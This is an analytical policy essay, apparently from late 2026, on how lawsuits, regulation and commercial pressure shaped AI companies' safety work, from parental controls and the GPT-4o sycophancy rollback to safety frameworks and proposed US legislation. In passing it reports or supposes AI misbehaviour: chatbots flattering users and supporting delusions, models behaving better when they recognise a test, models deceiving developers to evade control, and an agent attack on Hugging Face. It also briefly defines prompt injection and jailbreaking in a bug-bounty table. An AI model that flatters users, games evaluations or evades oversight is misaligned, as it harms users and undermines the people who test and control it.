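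OpenAI launched the parental controls five weeks after the Raine family sued. They let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to separate children from adults. In October 2025 it said it would allow erotica for verified adults, a policy that would be hard to defend if it didn't know who was a child. ChatGPT for Teens came about two months after Florida sued and probably took longer than that to build, so that suit is unlikely to be the main cause.

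OpenAI made another change that autumn that covered adults, whom neither product was meant for. It worked with more than 170 clinicians on how its default model handled psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance, and reported in October 2025 that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65% to 80%. OpenAI was grading its own model, and the lawsuit may have sped up work already under way. Even so, the safety budget seems more likely to have grown than to have stayed fixed, because under a fixed budget the rush to build parental controls should have delayed this work.

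xAI's response followed the law most literally. It first restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Five days later it said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Character.AI, by contrast, did not confine its ban to the country where families were suing. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the same limit for teenagers there.

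Besides pressure from regulators, xAI faced public outrage over the images, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Adults did benefit in this case, since many of the people in the photographs were women, but some sexual deepfakes were still on Grok's website in June.

Italy acted against Replika to protect children and fragile users, but Luka removed erotic role play for adults all over the world. Some users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight, and in March 2023 Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The removal could equally well have been a response to press reports in January that the chatbot was making unwanted sexual advances. Luka also added an age check, but it did not reliably keep children out, which is close to what Edelman describes.

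### Reporting child abuse material

American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. Since May 2024, a large service that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense.

OpenAI sent the center 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about fourfold, so reports per user rose about 20-fold. OpenAI attributed the increase to growth, new ways of uploading images, and its late-2024 spending on reviewing reports. The timing also fits the higher fines and a voluntary pledge on child safety that OpenAI and other AI companies made in April 2024. Staff would presumably want to stop this material regardless of the law. Most adult users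 gain nothing directly from the reporting, but it can help adults whose childhood abuse images are still circulating.

A high count of reports doesn't necessarily mean that children are safer, because a report can satisfy a company's compliance department without helping anyone find an abuser. The center said that Amazon's reports, which made up most of the AI-linked total in 2025, gave too little information about the images' origin for police to act. Virginia and Oregon make a similar allegation about many of xAI's reports.

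The reporting duty still gives companies and the public a number to track, but no American law requires a company to count the users it has harmed by flattering them.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The strongest evidence that companies fix problems without enforcement is OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it did not yet factor their work into launch decisions. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers'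 impressions and launched the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and criticism from AI experts and former executives. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

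In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of default personalities. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it had found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try some updates on volunteers first.

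No court or regulator seems to have prompted any of this. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case was still three weeks away, and nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a death. As in the worked example, publicity raised the company's share of the harm. It did so within a weekend because the flattery was blatant enough to look ridiculous in a screenshot. The fix was also unusually cheap, since the old version was ready to use. We can therefore learn less from the episode about milder flattery, which users enjoy and seldom post online to mock.

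### Measuring sycophancy afterwards

OpenAI later tackled the milder kind. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%, on prompts designed to provoke them. It also estimated from real conversations that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These figures suggest that the April withdrawal had returned users to a model that was still fairly sycophantic. The first death lawsuit against the company came 19 days after GPT-5's release, so it could not have prompted this work.

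In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3. That December, Anthropic reported that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than its earlier Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. We can't rank the companies from these numbers, because the companies used different tests and mostly graded themselves. But both did this work voluntarily, and it helped adults as much as children.

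Not all customers welcomed the improvement. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It also made GPT-5 warmer, while saying that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had caused deaths and delusions. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Low demand may be the whole reason, but demand had presumably been low for some time, and the families' lawsuits probably made the model easier to give up.

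## What company safety frameworks and research cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure sycophancy, but neither company's *safety framework* sets a level of sycophancy that would hold back a new model. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. Companies choose most of what their frameworks cover, which gives some evidence of what they take seriously.

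### Which risks can delay a release

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy on the dangers they consider most serious and a legal document for regulators. The voluntary policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The legal documents are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic (2026) describes on its website. The other rows of the table are based on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

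| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation or persuasion | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes for self-improvement; otherwise exploratory | Named, no threshold | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Only in the legal document | Yes | Only in the legal document | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but exploratory | No |
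| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Named, no figure | Named, no figure | Named, no figure | Named, no figure | No |

A threshold usually describes something a model can do. At OpenAI, a model reaches the middle of three biological and chemical tiers when it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests before it first releases a new frontier model. If the model reaches a critical threshold, staff build safeguards, check whether people can get round them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to accept that argument before the company releases the model to the public.

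These commitments bind the companies less than they appear to. Google DeepMind may judge a release less risky because a rival's equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards. As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to promise a pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026 it has promised delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, criticises DeepMind for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

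Only xAI mentions sycophancy as a risk to manage. It groups sycophancy with deception as a trait that might make loss of control more likely, and says it trains models against both. The previous version of its framework, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), cited a test for sycophancy but set no pass mark.

These documents omit ordinary flattery mainly because they are about catastrophes. California's SB 53, for example, counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic only if a single incident causes it. If flattery cost each of 500 million users five dollars, the total would be $2.5 billion, but it wouldn't count because no single incident caused it.

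The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model evading its developer's or user's control; or certain harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight. That conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, so even this statute, written for frontier AI, relies partly on centuries-old crimes to define what it covers.

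### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said at the time that it would not release any model rated above medium, so this rule could in principle have blocked the release of a more persuasive model.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning with its tools and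 investigating misuse. Safety experts were split over the new framework as a whole.

Persuasion arguably fails the last criterion, since most of the effect in the experiments described earlier faded within a month. But an election result is hard to reverse even if voters later change their minds back. Persuasion is also measurable, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed.

OpenAI was in step with its industry. Two months later, the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded, described an emerging consensus on which domains belong in a framework. The report named weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but not persuasion.

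### The EU code puts it back

The following month, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act obliges companies behind the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code is a voluntary way of showing that they do. The *Code of Practice* itself warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter specifies four risks that signatories have to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must then base go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). (The duty is separate from the ban on manipulative AI systems in Article 5 of the Act.)

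This is about as close as we can get to testing whether a legal duty changes what companies work on. Only the European rules required companies to cover persuasion, which the industry had just left off its list and California's law also omitted. The table compares six companies before and after, including Microsoft, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) now has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

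| Company | Signed the code's safety chapter | Manipulation just before the code | Manipulation by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Not covered | Exploratory threshold |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not covered | Threshold |
| OpenAI | Yes | Dropped in April 2025 | Named in the legal document, no threshold |
| Anthropic | Yes | Not covered | Named in the legal document only |
| xAI | Yes | Not covered | Named, no stated measures |
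| Meta | No | Not covered | Not covered |

All five signatories added manipulation to their frameworks, and Meta, which refused to sign, did not. With only six companies, this could be a coincidence. If exactly one of them was always going to leave manipulation out, there was a one in six chance that it would be Meta. The companies also chose whether to sign, so signing may not have caused the difference. Meta still has the underlying duty under the AI Act, and may cover manipulation in a document it has not published.

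The timing of these changes is more convincing than the count. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework for California's law and included no manipulation category. It added one in June 2026, with a footnote citing the EU code. Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025 as a response to California's law, and manipulation was not among the risks it listed. By late July 2026, manipulation was on the list. OpenAI reintroduced the subject on 28 May 2026, in a document it described as explaining how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and xAI both acted in the ten weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

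The three domains in Meta's framework match California's list almost exactly. Meta announced that the framework's latest revision added a section on loss of control, a risk in California's definition that the older version did not cover.

### A new heading, or new work?

The code evidently got the word "manipulation" into these documents. It is much less clear that it got anyone to do more about manipulation.

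OpenAI has risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which is roughly what it argued when it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. That may well be right for influence operations, where the pattern shows up across many accounts and no single model test would reveal it. But without a risk tier, manipulation still cannot block a release at OpenAI in the way that a biological threat can.

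xAI's framework looks even more like paperwork. xAI explains how it addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, each under its own heading, but there is no such heading for manipulation. Its definition of manipulation risk matches Google DeepMind's word for word, and two sentences on accepting leftover risk match OpenAI's. Those sentences refer to "risk tiers", but xAI's risk sections define no tiers.

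The revision also removed the only numerical limits. Under the 2025 version, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time in a test that pressures models to lie. The limit on lying was too loose for its removal to matter much, but an outsider could have checked the limit on biology and chemistry answers. California can seek penalties from a company that departs from its own published framework, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer one without numbers. That may be why xAI dropped them, though this is a guess. It fits Edelman's account of employers who met a vague legal duty with visible procedures.

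Google DeepMind did considerably more. In September 2025, about two months after the code came out, it announced a threshold for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

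In such a test, as Google DeepMind (2026) describes it, researchers record participants' attitudes and then randomly assign each person to use no AI, a chatbot explicitly instructed to steer them, or a chatbot that steers them without explicit instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, check whether participants act differently, and tell them what the study was about. They assess both efficacy, meaning whether the model changes people, and propensity, meaning how readily it uses manipulation.

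In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model had not reached the threshold. That result is hard to interpret because the threshold is not numerical. For example, the definition doesn't make clear whether the 9.4-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found is "substantial". DeepMind describes the research as being at an early stage and expects to revise the threshold.

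DeepMind's researchers had published work on harmful persuasion in 2024, so the company might have added the category and run its tests even without the code.

The new categories also leave out most of what ordinary users encounter. DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses the model to do harm, and OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. A companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving would not clearly qualify under either company's category, and one that flatters them almost certainly would not.

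### What companies pay outsiders to find

Safety frameworks cover a handful of developers. For the wider industry, the best comparison between what companies look for and what goes wrong comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared the bounty and disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

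Among the vendors studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among policies that did mention them, acceptance varied widely by type of problem.

| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
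| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors would accept a report about them. The 5% exaggerates the contrast because it counts every vendor, including the large majority whose policies don't mention AI. Among the 22 policies that take a position on harmful output, nearly half accept reports about it.

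The table only partly supports the idea that law sets priorities. There are well-established legal grounds for acting on data breaches and unauthorised access, while the grounds for acting on a false answer from a chatbot are usually weak. But few bounties cover discrimination, even though the legal grounds for acting on it are strong in most countries. Companies also have a clear commercial interest in the top rows. Google, for instance, says it accepts reports of model copying because models contain sensitive intellectual property.

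The vendors' explanations are mostly about whether they can fix the problem. OpenAI says in its policy that model safety issues are unsuitable for a bounty because they are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it, and may be impossible to prevent completely. These arguments are reasonable, because a bounty works best for a flaw that an outsider can reproduce and an engineer can patch, and a model's tendency to flatter meets neither condition. Some companies route such complaints elsewhere, such as to Google's separate programme for abuse risks or OpenAI's unpaid reporting channel. Piao and colleagues note that they could not observe internal testing or private bounty programmes.

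### What companies publish

Research papers show a similar gap. In 2025 Ilan Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and dated from January 2020 to March 2025. They found that company research increasingly focused on work done before release, such as aligning and testing models, while interest in problems after release, such as bias, had declined. The research gaps they identified included persuasive and addictive features, misinformation, hallucinations and copyright.

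The lack of research on persuasive and addictive features fits the argument that legal exposure drove research, because few laws covered them. But copyright also got little research, even though AI companies faced dozens of copyright suits by early 2025. The companies may have left copyright to their lawyers. They may also have avoided publishing anything a plaintiff could quote, in which case legal exposure would reduce the number of papers while increasing unpublished work.

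In an earlier count, Oscar Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, but they included only work relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents. That definition would have excluded most research on everyday flattery, however much there was.

### Weapons and cyberattacks came first

The best evidence against a legal explanation is that the companies wrote their frameworks before the legal duties took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks covering weapons and dangerous autonomy by the end of 2023. The EU duty to assess systemic risks took effect in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. No regulator had fined anyone over an AI-assisted biological weapon, and as far as anyone knows no such weapon existed.

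According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A match between a company's list of risks and California's therefore doesn't show that the company followed the law, since legislators may have copied the companies.

Companies may have put these risks first for several reasons other than law. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. The company still uses its own definition of catastrophic risk, which includes existential threats, and covers the statutory definitions in separate documents. Governments were also interested in these risks. NIST, a US government agency, helped xAI decide which steps towards a biological weapon to block, as did the research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

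Ease of measurement also helps explain what companies' safety frameworks and research cover. A company can give a model a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, or the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, and have a score the same day. The company would have to follow people for months to learn whether a chatbot damages friendships. In the multitask model described earlier, a reward from investors or governments for measurable work would shift effort just as a legal penalty does.

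Law may still have played a part. Companies could see regulation coming in 2023 and may have hoped to shape it. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, the victims' families would sue for negligence and wrongful death, both well-established claims. A company might well prepare for that lawsuit years before any regulator asked it to.

Still, differences between companies are too large for law to explain. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade companies on safety, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade, although both companies are American and signed the EU code's safety chapter. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last. If strict law were enough to make companies careful, Mistral should have done better. The grades are reviewers' judgements and partly reward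 transparency, so they are a rough guide to what companies do internally.

### The missing budgets

A company's framework is also a poor guide to how much work it does on a risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet Anthropic restricts what its models will do in cybersecurity, vets security professionals who want fewer restrictions, and has given more than 40 additional organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find flaws in important software. Companies could likewise be doing more work on sycophancy than their frameworks suggest. A company could also list a risk in its framework and assign nobody to it.

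Spending figures would settle this, but none of the five companies appears to publish its safety budget or staff numbers by type of harm. The best-known public figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team within a year, and journalists later reported that the team had never received close to that share.

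Without budget figures, nobody can tell whether the EU code led to extra work on manipulation, whether companies spend too little on sycophancy for the harm it does, or whether lawsuits over children took staff away from other problems. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, ten of whom work on sycophancy. After a lawsuit, it hires 50 people for child safety and two more for sycophancy. The share working on sycophancy falls from 10% to about 8%, even though the company is doing more about it. If the company instead hires nobody and moves five of the ten to child safety, the share falls to 5% and the work is cut in half. In both cases, the public would see new parental controls and an announcement about protecting teenagers.

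## Proposals to make enforcement follow severity

Several officials want to close gaps in the law so that the worst harms get the strongest enforcement, whatever legal category they fall into. They want this even though nobody can show how much the gaps distort companies' safety work, since companies don't publish their safety budgets. Opponents think the existing categories are worth keeping, even where they match severity badly.

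### The case for keeping the old categories

A company can find out what counts as fraud before it releases a chatbot, but not what a future prosecutor will consider severe.

Fixed categories also restrain officials who want to punish an opponent. Robert Jackson, then US attorney general, warned in 1940 that the greatest danger was prosecutors choosing a person first and then looking for an offence. A general offence of causing serious harm with AI would make an offence easy to find. Even under existing law, enforcement depends a lot on who holds office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas in November 2026. All three states are suing OpenAI, and the new officials will decide whether to continue.

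In a Techdirt article about the FTC's proposal on steering, Keith Fentonmiller raises a free speech objection. He gives the example of Truthly, an openly Catholic chatbot that promises to tell users the truth. He thinks the FTC could accuse it of false advertising for giving religious answers. A regulator that ranked persuasion by severity would have a similar problem, because it would have to decide which changes of belief are harmful.

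Acting on a poorly measured harm can also backfire. As Fentonmiller recounts, in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television adverts for sugary foods aimed at children. The Washington Post mocked the idea as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. Under that pressure, the FTC wrote its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, which ordinarily excludes emotional harm. Nearly fifty years later, that exclusion makes it harder for the agency to act against AI flattery.

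### The case for acting on severity

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, thinks delay is the bigger danger. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argues that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and "failed". Representative Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems.

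The argument for these proposals is strongest when the harm is irreversible. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital and patients die, a court can make the developer pay damages but cannot undo the deaths. Governor Newsom accepted this point even as he vetoed California's SB 1047, writing that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Diffuse harm raises a different problem, because each person may lose too little to sue over. In 2024 the European Commission estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers in the EU at least €7.9 billion a year, which is under €18 per resident. The Commission could at least estimate that loss in euros, but nobody has a comparable figure for friendships damaged by AI flattery, so any penalty based on the severity of that harm would be a guess.

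### Criminal liability for companies

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed making companies criminally liable when their chatbots help with crimes. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026) reports that a company would be liable if its AI product "participates in a crime", whether it owns, controls or only distributes the product. The proposal would target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists possible sanctions, including large fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in Florida. Lawmakers cannot consider the plan before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

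The proposal apparently removes the main obstacle in the Florida State University investigation, the need to prove that someone at the company intended the crime. It could cover a chatbot that advised a gunman, and perhaps an agent that hacked a website, but not lawful persuasion or flattery. It is not really based on severity, because a chatbot can participate in shoplifting as well as in murder.

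A company facing such a law would probably refuse many innocent questions. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask about ammunition is planning a crime, and a filter refuses 99% of the people planning crimes and 1% of everyone else. It would refuse about 1,000 innocent people, such as hunters and novelists, for each criminal it stopped. Some people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting, but few would to prevent shoplifting. The word "distributes" could also cover app stores and websites that host other people's models, unless the final text uses "practical control" to exclude them.

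### A duty of care and stricter liability

A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, including kinds of harm that no statute names. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. A defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Since *L* rises with the damage, this test follows severity more closely than any list of offences.

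*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in which Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. Negligence law already imposes something similar, so a new duty would matter most if a regulator could enforce it without an injured plaintiff. It might then cover manipulation and model deception as well as break-ins. But judges would apply a vague standard in hindsight, and companies might respond with paperwork, as Edelman found employers did. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have removed some protections while adding this one.

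Stricter liability makes a company pay even if it was careful. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A victim like Hugging Face would then have less to prove about OpenAI's test environment. The European Union is also tightening liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised. It also lets a court presume that a defect caused the injury where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

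These laws reduce disputes about carelessness and sometimes about causation, but the plaintiff must still show a loss the law recognises. They can also fail when a company owes more than it has, as the Character.AI bankruptcy illustrates. Requiring insurance would make victims more likely to collect, but small developers might be unable to buy it.

### Approval before release

A licensing system would avoid most of the obstacles in a lawsuit. The regulator would not need a victim, a loss or proof of intent, because the company would have to show that its model was acceptable before releasing it. In principle, this could cover every failure a test can detect, including manipulation. The idea once had industry support. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

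A licensing regulator may approve a dangerous model, particularly if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the company can then cite the approval in its defence. The regulator may also block a safe model for political reasons. The present American arrangement shows how hard political blocking would be to detect. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

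Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government a much narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The company calls these "sensible policies", but Shakeel Hashim of the AI newsletter Transformer argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A high threshold limits political misuse, but officials may have to wait until the danger is very close.

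### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on the most advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
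|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards; power to block models that look too dangerous |
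| Status on 4 December | Revised bill, not law | Introduced 3 December, not law | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. He wanted uniform national rules that would not undermine "American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

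As described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July version defined catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's SB 53 does. But it listed loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning injury, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to go further after that attack and add rules on containing models.

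The July bill's emergency powers had limits intended to prevent abuse. A provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, called it "a visibility bill at heart" but one with strong enforcement powers.

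Its safety benchmark was weaker than Hand's test. Inspectors would ask only whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model would pass, even if a $1 billion precaution could cut the chance of disaster to 2%. Hand's test would require that precaution because it would reduce the expected loss by $30 billion.

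The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least give companies rules they could read and challenge.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing irreversible harm. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Maloy of Utah is its only Republican backer. The limits on capability gains could be ineffective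 if the center chose a measure that companies could easily game, and they could slow useful medical research along with dangerous work.

Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The odds may improve then, because Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But they would still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto a bill. Committee leaders are also arguing over who should handle AI, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress has been slow to act even on bills that cleared committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

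### Penalties that grow with the number of people affected

A legislature could tell courts to multiply an estimated harm per person by the number of people affected. European data protection law already has a rough version of this, since fines depend partly on how many people were affected and how much damage they suffered. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so the maximum would grow with time but not with the number of users.

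This kind of penalty could make small harms expensive enough that companies fix them. However, it changes only the sanction, so somebody still has to prove that the company broke a law. The size of the fine also depends on an estimate of the harm to each user, which may be very poor. With 100 million users, a harm of ten cents each gives a fine of $10 million, and a harm of ten dollars each gives $1 billion. The evidence on flattery is far too weak to choose between these estimates. A company whose popular chatbot had a slight fault could also owe more than one whose little-used chatbot had driven several users into psychosis.

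### Compulsory incident data

Compulsory reporting would help with harms that nobody outside the company notices. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws for advanced AI, and Congress has considered a federal version. Which events must be reported depends on how each law defines an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a "critical safety incident", so it would have covered more near misses. But it left out models that deceive their developers to avoid controls, which the state laws include. It also dropped the rule that catastrophic damage must come from a single incident, so damage from many separate events could in theory be added together.

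None of these definitions covers ordinary chats. To learn about sycophancy, a regulator would need companies to test random samples of conversations and publish the results. Companies might object to being forced to describe speech, even though the requirement would not punish anyone for it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A company might also train its model to do well on the official test without making it less flattering elsewhere.

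### A right to sue over manipulation

Legislators could let people sue over manipulation without proving a loss. Such a law can expose companies to very large damages, as happened in Illinois, which allows these suits over face scans and fingerprints. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could be liable for every scan of an employee's finger, and the company estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The following year legislators limited each person to one recovery.

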